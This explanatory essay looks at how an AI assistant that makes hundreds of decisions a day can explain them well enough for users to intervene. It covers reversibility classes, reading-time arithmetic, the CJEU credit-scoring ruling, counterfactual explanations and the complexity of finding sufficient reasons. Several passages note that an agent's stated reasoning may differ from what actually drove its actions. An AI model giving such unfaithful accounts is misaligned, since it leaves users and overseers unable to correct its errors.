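# Explaining an automated assistant's many choices so that users can intervene

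## Explanation, intervention and the limits of a user's time

An automated assistant, or agent, is software that chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as editing files, answering mail, moving appointments or buying things. Whenever it chooses one option over others, including doing nothing, it makes a decision that the user would otherwise have made. An intervention is anything the user does to change the outcome, whether by refusing, stopping, correcting, undoing or appealing against an action. Users can intervene sensibly only if they know enough about what the assistant chose and why. Researchers have worked for decades on explaining a single automated decision, but explaining several hundred a day to someone with twenty minutes to spare is a different problem.

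Assistants of this kind reached a mass public in 2026. Steele's *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (2026) reports that Google's Tasks, the part of its Gemini assistant that acts for the user, began in May as a service for paying subscribers called Gemini Spark. In November Google made it free in six countries. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that it draws on the user's mail, calendar, files, passwords and payment cards. In one errand that a Google vice president described, Gemini found the two nearest car dealerships, called both at once, booked a service and put it in his calendar, all in under five minutes. Even that errand involves deciding which dealerships to call, which offer to accept and whether the slot clashes with anything that matters. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI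 have rival products, which CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* compared in October.

### What an intervention needs

Suppose an automated assistant moves a user's dental appointment to make room for a work meeting. To correct this, the user has to notice that the appointment moved, understand why, know that another arrangement was possible, and still have time to act and a control that works.

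Noticing the assistant's decisions is harder than it sounds. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a concise report of the result can hide the step at which the decisive action took place. Decisions to do nothing are even harder to notice, since an email that the assistant ranked as unimportant and left unanswered produces no event to report. Users may also fail to understand a decision even when they can read an explanation of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. An explanation can also leave too much out, so a user who learns only that the appointment was moved may assume that the meeting could not be.

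Users tend to lose control when they run out of time to intervene. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request made only after an irreversible action as notification, no longer control. Even a control that works perfectly can fail to protect users. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users to review each task and tap "Decline" or "Confirm", but then mentions a "Confirm all" button, which confirms the whole list whether or not the user has read it.

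Philosophers and lawyers who study human oversight classify its requirements differently. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power roughly covers time and a working control, and epistemic access covers the rest of the list above. The other two conditions concern the person. Someone unwilling to make the effort is not an effective overseer, however good the information and controls are. That matters more for a personal assistant than for an industrial plant, because the overseer is an ordinary user who acquired the assistant to save effort. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, addresses this difficulty more directly by including how often a person must intervene, and with how much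 effort, among the factors that decide whether intervention is feasible.

### Intervenability and reversibility

Herrmann (2025) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that designers should build for intervention from the start. Herrmann uses "intervention" narrowly, to mean a temporary change to an automated process that then resumes by itself. This excludes emergency stops, which end the process, and reconfiguration, which changes it permanently. Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in trucks, which some drivers switch off near motorway entrances because it brakes unnecessarily there, and then forget to switch back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would prevent the unnecessary braking without leaving drivers unprotected for the rest of the journey.

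Herrmann calls a system intervenable if its interface gives users the information they need to decide whether and how to intervene, always shows who is in control, makes the controls quick to reach, lets users end an intervention and undo its effects, and keeps a record of it. Herrmann also expects interventions to be rare. People who run many automated processes at once lack the capacity and time to watch each one, and a user who keeps making the same correction needs the system reconfigured. The requirements come from general design rules and worked examples, not from experiments. Herrmann knows of no complete intervention interface, only isolated features such as the party mode on a heating system.

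Undoing is the hardest of these requirements to meet, because it depends on the action as much as on the interface. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The dental appointment fails the second condition, since the user can restore the calendar entry but only the dental practice can restore the slot. Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to derive five classes, which the table pairs with examples from a personal assistant's work.

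| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading the calendar |
| R1, restorable | The user puts back a saved state that no outsider has seen | Relabelling a private note |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | An order with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who can open a shared folder |
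| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls it or makes up for it | Sending a confidential file to a client |

Disclosure always falls in the last class, because deleting a message does not make its reader forget it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) is less strict, and counts an erroneous notification as something that a cancellation message can counterbalance. The stricter reading is safer for deciding which actions a user should see before they happen.

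An undo button can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file to its state before an agent's edit, they erased a later edit by someone else in all eight trials that included one. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits touched the same line. It also isn't obvious from a tool's name how hard its effects are to undo. The two researchers sorted 536 agent tools into classes, with higher numbers for effects that are harder to undo. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4, but these are draft labels. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher.

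### What makes an explanation sufficient

An explanation is sufficient if it lets a particular user decide correctly whether to intervene, and how. A single line may be enough for this, even though a true and complete account may not be. For example, an assistant might report, "Moved the dentist from Thursday to the 14th, because the client could only meet on Thursday." That tells a user with toothache enough to ask for Thursday back, and other users enough to accept the change.

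Explanations meant to win a user's trust can look much like those meant to help the user intervene. Miller (2017) observes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey drawing on more than 250 social science publications, that an explainer who wants trust may do better with a less likely but more convincing reason than with the true cause. Such an explanation succeeds when the user leaves the decision alone, even if the decision is wrong. Explanations also serve different readers. According to Shi and DiFranzo, auditors need to know which permissions and policy version were in force, while developers need the full sequence of steps and errors. Users need a clear account of the consequential actions and of what they can still change.

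The published material on agents is most useful to developers. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers. They found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces (records of what the agent did), 6 clearly described the points at which someone could stop the agent, and 2 clearly described recovery after a mistake. Products may contain controls that these documents don't describe.

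The short account for the user need not list every cause of an event, because people rarely want them all. According to Miller, they ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, and they are content with one or two causes. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the one the questioner expected the foil, and an answer that addresses both is a contrastive explanation. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil might be leaving the door closed, opening the window, or letting Michael open the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she did not leave the door closed. It does not explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for either.

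The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the rule behind this, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes as the Difference Condition: to explain why P rather than Q, cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. That makes contrastive explanations short. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Wings, eyes and stingers drop out, although a complete explanation would need them. (A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to come out differently, is a close relative.)

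The contrast also helps someone who may want to intervene, because it names an alternative, which is one of the things they need to know. For example, "Took the 7:00 flight rather than the 9:00, which costs £60 more" explains the choice and identifies the 9:00 flight as a possible correction.

Users often leave the foil unstated, and Miller notes that software may then have to infer it. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" does not help, because a full answer to that has to list every cause of P. People also tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, and they can't be surprised by a decision they never saw. An assistant that reports hundreds of decisions to a user who has asked about none of them has to guess, for each one, what the user would have expected instead.

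### The arithmetic of a day

Suppose an assistant makes 400 decisions a day, and each has a good contrastive explanation that takes 30 seconds to read and judge. These numbers are illustrative but plausible. In the 1,209 recorded runs without an attack that Waghmare and Sufi analysed, the agent called a tool about seven times per run, so 400 calls would be about 55 errands, if each sorted email counts as part of an errand.

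Reading all 400 explanations takes 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. A user with 20 minutes can read 40, a tenth of them. Now let 4 of the 400 decisions be wrong, and let the user pick the 40 at random. The chance that all four errors are among the 360 unread decisions is

(360 × 359 × 358 × 357) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.655

so the user finds at least one error with a probability of about 34.5 per cent, roughly one day in three. Finding all four is a matter of one day in more than eleven thousand. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding even one, the user would have to read 175 explanations, which takes almost an hour and a half.

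This favourable case assumes that every explanation is sufficient, that an error is still correctable when the user reaches it, and that the fortieth explanation gets as much care as the first. The last assumption is doubtful, given what Mitchell and colleagues, among others, call approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Spending more time on checking is a poor remedy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the burden of oversight can undermine the reason for having an agent. A person who spends three hours a day checking an assistant might have done much of the work in that time.

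### Ways out and their price

One option is to shorten each explanation. At three seconds apiece, all 400 fit into the 20 minutes. Three seconds is enough to read "archived a newsletter", but not to read a reason and a rejected alternative and think about them, so the user will miss some errors even after reading the explanations. With random sampling, each error has a one-in-ten chance of being in the part the user reads. Short explanations therefore do better if they expose more than one error in ten, which is easy when the error is a wrong recipient but hard when it is a subtly bad purchase.

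If the assistant explains only some of its decisions, it can explain each of those in full. If it could include all four errors among the 40 decisions it shows, the user would catch every one in the same 20 minutes. Reversibility is a natural basis for the choice, since the user doesn't need to check an action today that can be undone tomorrow, but reversibility alone leaves too many decisions to check. In the runs without an attack, the reversibility rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, slightly more than a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing. At that rate, the user would have to check 87 of 400 decisions a day, which would take about 43 minutes. The runs came from benchmark tasks and a single model, so the share may differ in a real household. Whatever the share, the user doesn't see the decisions left out, and these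 may include errors, because an assistant that has misread an instruction has no particular reason to flag the decisions that follow from the misreading.

The assistant can also explain its rules instead of its individual decisions. Explaining twenty rules at a minute each would fill the time budget, but one of them ("newsletters unopened for a month go to the archive") might cover a hundred decisions. Some users already work this way on their own initiative, such as the software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), who exercised control before they gave an agent its first prompt. However, a user can agree with the newsletter rule without foreseeing that it will archive the bulletin from a child's school. Approving a general plan has the same weakness, since it cannot catch an error in the details of one step.

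Alternatively, a second system can check the assistant's decisions and call the user only when something looks wrong. This saves the most time, but the user no longer judges the decisions that the checker passes. It also helps only if the checker is independent of the assistant. Otherwise, the same system may act, explain the action and check the result. Shi and DiFranzo found independence clearly described in just 4 of their 63 documents. Even an independent checker can use up the time it was meant to save. If it raises a false alarm on one correct decision in ten, a day's 396 correct decisions produce about 40 false alarms. At 30 seconds each, these take up the user's 20 minutes and leave no time for real errors.

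## One refused contract: what a court accepts as an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK wanted to know why. Her case went through four Austrian bodies before reaching the Court of Justice of the EU, whose ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addresses what a company owes someone who asks for an explanation of an automated decision.

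### What the company told her

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. She could learn little from this, and it may not have described the calculation behind the refusal. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information she received indicated very good credit standing, while the profile used to refuse her the contract indicated that she could not afford €10 a month.

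An Austrian federal court held in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company disclosed nothing further. CK asked the city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to enforce the ruling, but it refused because it thought the company had already told her enough. CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what a proper answer would contain. The expert listed the data about CK that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

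A patient person could recompute the score from that material, but she might still not know what had counted against her. The list would also contain data about other people. In 2022 the Vienna court referred both problems to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

### The Court's test

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU first compared this phrase across the law's language versions. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian a word for "relevant", while the English "meaningful" can suggest either understandable or worth having. The court held that these meanings complement each other.

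The Court then asked what the information is for. Article 22 of the GDPR covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where the law permits such a decision for a contract or with the person's consent, that person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. People cannot fully use these rights if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore judges an explanation by whether it enables someone to challenge the decision, which is close to asking whether it is enough for an intervention.

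Under the court's test, a company must explain the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and let the person understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the system used those data. A complicated system does not excuse a company from this duty.

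A complex formula alone fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Much of the expert's list would therefore not count as an explanation on its own. The judgment does not stop a company from also giving the formula to customers who can use it.

Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a clear and concise account of the wrong calculation would also fail the test. The Court held that if CK's real profile differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had given her, the company had to explain the difference. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar worry about agents, whose stated reasoning may not be the reasoning they used.

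Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where that would reveal such a secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The customer may have to rely on an official to check what she cannot see, which is workable for one disputed contract but hard to imagine for every decision an assistant makes in a day.

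The judges also said that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. They left that decision to that court, so companies cannot assume that such an explanation will always be enough.

### How different data would have changed the result

An explanation like this is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. The applicant learns something useful without having to understand the model, and without the bank having to publish it.

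Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, separates this from the contrastive explanation, because a counterfactual question is about a hypothetical case and not about something the system actually did. (Counterfactuals also differ from sufficient reasons in the formal sense, which are sets of facts that fix the decision whatever the other facts are.)

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues search for an alternative set of facts x′ that is as close as possible to the real facts x but leads to the desired result y′. Where f is the scoring model, they minimise

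λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises alternatives that miss the desired result, and a larger λ makes that penalty heavier. The second term, d, measures how far the alternative is from the person's actual facts. So that euros and years can be added together, d divides the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies between people, measured as the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median).

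Suppose a lender calculates a score as follows and accepts anyone with at least 60 points:

score = monthly income / 20 − debts / 100 + 10 × years at current address

An applicant earns €1,800 a month, owes €6,000 and moved in a year ago. These figures give a score of 90 − 60 + 10 = 40 points, and the lender refuses. Let the typical variation be €400 for income, €2,500 for debts and four years for time at the current address. Each change in the table adds exactly the missing 20 points.

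| What would have had to differ | Distance | What the applicant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €2,200, not €1,800 | 400/400 = 1.0 | Find better-paid work |
| Debts of €4,000, not €6,000 | 2,000/2,500 = 0.8 | Repay €2,000 |
| Three years at the address, not one | 2/4 = 0.5 | Wait two years |
| Income of €2,000 and debts of €5,000 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | A bit of both |

All four explanations are true, and there are endless other combinations. The main weakness of counterfactuals is that many of them fit one refusal, so someone has to choose. The formula selects the change with the smallest distance, which here is the time at the address, the one thing the applicant can't speed up. If most of the lender's customers were students who had moved recently, the typical variation in time at an address might be one year instead of four. The distance for the address would then rise to 2.0, and the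 nearest counterfactual would be to repay €2,000, even though the applicant and the scoring rule were the same.

The choice matters because the lender may not want the same thing as the applicant. A lender that sells debt consolidation might prefer to talk about debts, and one that wants no further argument might prefer to cite the address. An applicant might also follow the advice and still be refused. Someone who moves to another city for a better-paid job gains points for income but loses them for the new address. The lender may also have changed its formula by the time an applicant has saved €2,000.

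Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer. The Court's test also supports giving several, because an applicant told only about the address would not learn that the lender also used income and debts, and so might not understand which data the system used.

### Four reasons on an American notice

American lenders have a simpler duty under a rule called Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This adverse-action notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

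The official commentary on the rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but it describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or by how much. The lender must still give the real reasons, and cannot leave out a principal one just because it would look odd to the applicant.

Because the notice gives only a few reasons, the lender again has to choose, and the commentary accepts several methods. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose that people who just pass average 110 points for income, −70 for debts and 20 for their address. The applicant above, with 90, −60 and 10, is 20 points behind on income and 10 behind on address, so income is the main reason. If the averages for all applicants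 are 120, −50 and 50, the applicant is 30 points behind them on income and 40 behind on address, so address is the main reason under that method.

Both lists are accurate, but one compares the applicant with someone who barely passed and the other with a typical applicant. A notice that doesn't name the comparison can leave the reader guessing which one was used. Such a notice is quick to read, though, and lenders can produce any number of them. A counterfactual is a little longer but gives the applicant something to aim for.

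### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies as it did when the Court ruled, but EU lawmakers are considering changes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 22 currently works as a ban on significant decisions made by machines alone, with exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that a person explicitly consents to. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move away from a ban with limited exceptions. Among other changes, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

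The proposal may not be adopted in that form. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this should happen in February. Until the talks finish, someone in CK's position can rely on the 2025 judgment.

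Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring, even if a human made the final choice. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it would add little for CK.

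Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet is less clear. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission then proposed postponing the main rules on listed high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest, and Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the member states confirmed a compromise on the Act on 13 May 2026. Article 86 is not in the same chapter as the rules the Commission wanted to postpone, but it relies on that chapter to define which systems are high-risk, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it applies to a refusal in December 2026.

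Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive is more useful to someone who wants a decision changed. It gives people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must provide a contact person to discuss the decision with. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get a reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and a driver in a country that missed the deadline may still have to rely on the GDPR.

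Uber drivers have used GDPR requests for their data to defend their rights as workers, according to Turki (2026) in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Turki also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

Most of these rights belong to people who face a serious decision by a company or another organisation. Online platforms must also give reasons when they remove a user's post, and they do this on a far larger scale. An assistant that archives a newsletter or picks a flight will rarely affect its user seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The Court's test is still a useful standard for explaining such choices, but the user usually can't enforce it in court.

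### Whether such explanations help people act

The Court assumes that people who understand a decision are better able to contest it. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this assumption, but neither tested it directly.

Winikoff wrote software that answers contrastive questions about agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" contains six items, including that a colleague called Ann was not in her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two items: the agent had a card, and it preferred to use its own.

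Winikoff then generated 1,000 random agent plans and compared full and contrastive explanations. Once a full explanation had more than ten items, the typical contrastive one stayed about the same length however long the full one became. This helps with complicated decisions but not with large numbers of them, since each still needs an answer. The saving also shrinks if the user doesn't name an alternative, because the software then keeps any item relevant to at least one possible alternative.

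Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed answers from 104 of them. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and the third received none. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did. On a five-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. The contrastive group thought they understood the system better in only one of the six situations, and that result (p = 0.041) could easily be chance because there were six tests.

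Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations can reduce trust and confidence.

Participants preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others, and showed no clear preference in the rest. In one of the situations where they preferred the full version, the software explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Winikoff thinks participants may never have expected a toss. They may have wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at that moment, and the contrastive answer left out that the pancake was ready. An assistant explaining its choice of a flight or an appointment can also leave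 out the reason the user wants if it guesses wrong about which alternative the user had in mind.

This experiment measured trust, preferences and what people believed they understood. Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so higher trust counted as a good result. Participants didn't have to notice a mistake or decide whether to stop the robot. An explanation that makes people trust a faulty assistant would score well on the same questions. A study by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, came a little closer to testing judgement. It found that contrastive explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour did not significantly improve understanding, but did make people better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss.

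In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) started with the actions users would take. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers one that recommends which course a student should take. Each participant looked at a mock screen, thought aloud and described what they would do. The researchers used the interviews to catalogue 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action.

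The researchers counted 2,190 mental actions, such as comparing options or revising an expectation, which made up about 82 per cent of the total. The rest were 200 actions within the system and 270 outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. But the mental category is broad. One doctor, asked what information about the model's variables would lead to, said it would create more trust and added, "I know that's not an active verb." If trusting a system more counts as acting on an explanation, almost any explanation will seem to help people act.

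The catalogue is more informative about what people want to know. Participants asked how other data would have changed the output, which a counterfactual can show, and said they would use the answer to foresee possible outcomes, change a decision or ask for help with the system. But they most often mentioned outside sources they already trusted, such as clinical guidelines and teaching standards, that they could check the recommendation against. A counterfactual doesn't provide such a check. It can show that a different blood test result would have led to a different dose without giving the doctor any reason to think that either dose is right.

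The 14 professionals were reporting what they thought they would do in an imagined case, and they were deciding about a patient or a student, whereas CK was the person refused. Still, they raised a need that the Court's test does not cover. Information about how to get help or give feedback led to more actions outside the system than any other kind of information. Participants wanted to know what would happen after they reported a problem, and how soon. One doctor thought that a medical question should get an answer within 20 minutes, and a teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy any faith in the system. CK won her first court ruling in October 2019, and Dun & Bradstreet still owed her an explanation when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

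## Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision

The EU judgment and the American credit rules both leave lenders some choice about which facts to mention. Computer scientists have proposed a stricter test, which requires an explanation to include enough facts to guarantee the decision and no unnecessary ones. They call a set of facts that guarantees the decision a sufficient reason. A program can apply this test, and researchers can prove how much computation that takes. An explanation that passes may still not tell a user enough to decide whether to intervene.

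### A loan rule with three facts

Suppose a lender uses this rule:

approve if (high income AND no past default) OR guarantor

A lender refuses a loan to an applicant with a low income, no past default and no guarantor. The low income and the lack of a guarantor are sufficient reason, because the lender would refuse anyone with both, whether or not they had defaulted before. Neither is enough alone, since someone with a low income can still get the loan with a guarantor, and someone without a guarantor can get it with a high income and no past default.

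Let f be the rule, x the applicant and S a set of facts about x. S is a sufficient reason if f(z) = f(x) for every possible applicant z who matches x on the facts in S. It is minimal if removing any fact would make it insufficient. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) defines minimal sufficient reasons under the name "PI-explanations".

S is a contrastive reason if changing the facts in S can reverse the decision, so that f(z) ≠ f(x) for at least one z who matches x on everything outside S. The refused applicant has two minimal ones, income and guarantor, since changing either reverses the refusal. (A counterfactual explanation, like those in the credit cases, also gives the new values.)

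| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High income, no default, guarantor | Approve | Guarantor; or high income and no default |
| Anyone else with a guarantor | Approve | Guarantor |
| High income, no default, no guarantor | Approve | High income and no default |
| High income, past default, no guarantor | Refuse | Past default and no guarantor |
| Low income, no default, no guarantor | Refuse | Low income and no guarantor |
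| Low income, past default, no guarantor | Refuse | Low income and no guarantor; or past default and no guarantor |

A simple deletion procedure finds a minimal reason. It starts with all the facts, tries to drop each in turn, and leaves a fact out if the remaining ones still determine the decision. The result can depend on the order in which it tries the facts. For the applicant in the top row, trying to drop the guarantor first leaves "high income and no default", while trying income first leaves "guarantor". Both reasons are minimal, but only "guarantor" is the smallest.

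A decision can have an enormous number of minimal reasons. If a rule approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 conditions, and someone meets all 21, then any 11 of them form a minimal reason. There are 352,716 such reasons, all the same length, and there are no logical grounds for preferring one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that the number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

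### One explanation for every applicant

A global sufficient reason has to fix the decision for every possible applicant. Formally, f(z) = f(x) for any two applicants x and z who match on the facts in S. For the loan rule, this takes all three facts:

- Without income, the list can't separate two people with clean records and no guarantor, one of whom gets the loan.
- Without the default record, it can't separate two people with high incomes and no guarantor.
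- Without the guarantor, it can't separate two people with low incomes.

No decision in the table needs more than two facts to explain it, so the explanation that covers every decision is longer than any single decision requires. Bassan and colleagues prove that a rule has exactly one minimal global reason, and that it contains every fact that could by itself reverse the decision for at least one applicant. The gap can therefore be much wider than in the table. If an assistant sorts email using 200 facts, and each could by itself reverse the decision for some rare message, the global reason lists all 200, even if three facts are enough to explain the decision on any given message.

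The list also leaves out how the facts combine. An applicant who reads "income, past defaults and guarantor" can't tell that a guarantor alone is enough. Here the lender would do better to publish the rule, which is hardly longer.

### How hard the search is

Thirty facts form more than a billion possible sets, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check evidence for a "yes", even if finding that evidence takes far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The hardness results below assume that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, an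 assumption usually written P ≠ NP.

The complexity class coNP contains problems for which a program can quickly check evidence for a "no" answer, such as a counterexample. For problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, checking a proposed solution may itself be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem.

The table gives results for rules that use yes-or-no facts to reach a yes-or-no decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) covers explanations of individual decisions, and Bassan and colleagues cover global explanations. The points scores work like the lender's formula in the previous section, and the neural networks are layered and use a standard activation function (ReLU).

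| Task | Decision tree | Points score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether given facts are sufficient | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest global sufficient reason | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A decision tree reaches an outcome through a series of questions. To find the smallest change that reverses a refusal, a program can go through every path that ends in approval and pick the one with the fewest answers that differ from the applicant's. A sufficient reason for the refusal has to block all of these paths, so for each path it must include at least one of the applicant's answers that differs from what the path requires. In the loan example, one path to approval needs a guarantor and the other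 needs a high income, so the reason has to include both the lack of a guarantor and the lack of a high income. In a tree with hundreds of paths, a single fact may block dozens of them, and it is hard to find the smallest combination that blocks them all. A merely minimal reason is still easy to find for a tree, because the deletion procedure works and each check is quick.

With a neural network, even checking whether a set of facts is sufficient is hard, because some untried combination of the remaining facts might reverse the result. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is much easier with a points score, because a program can rank the facts by how strongly they pushed towards the outcome and add them in that order until the remaining facts can no longer change it.

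For trees and networks, finding a global reason is easier than explaining one decision, because there is only one minimal global reason and the deletion procedure finds it regardless of the order in which it tries deleting facts. It is harder for points scores, because how strongly a fact influences the decision depends on the applicant.

### Allowing exceptions

Sufficient reasons can be long because they allow no exceptions, however unlikely. A δ-sufficient reason relaxes this by requiring only that the decision stay the same with probability at least δ when the facts in the reason S are fixed and the others vary at random.

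Suppose each fact in the loan rule is as likely to be true as false, independently of the others. The lender then refuses three of the four equally likely kinds of applicant without a guarantor. "No guarantor" is therefore a 0.75-sufficient reason for the refusal, and a lender satisfied with 75 per cent could leave income out of the explanation. But if nine in ten applicants had a high income and nine in ten had a clean record, the lender would refuse only 19 per cent of those without a guarantor. "No guarantor" would then be a poor explanation of the same applicant's refusal under the same rule.

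Adding a true fact can also weaken a probabilistic reason. With even odds again, adding "no past default" to "no guarantor" lowers the probability of refusal from 75 to 50 per cent, because a clean record favours approval. This can make the deletion procedure fail. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a tree with three facts and a threshold of 5/8, where dropping any one fact makes the reason insufficient but dropping all three does not.

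They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds the smallest δ-sufficient reason for a decision tree, for any fixed δ above 0 and up to 1. If δ is part of the input, no such method finds even a minimal one. They also show that both tasks are tractable if each branch shares only a few facts with the rest of the tree. Finding a minimal reason is also tractable if the tree is monotone, meaning that switching a fact from "no" to "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal. The loan rule is monotone, since a high income, a clean record and a guarantor can only help.

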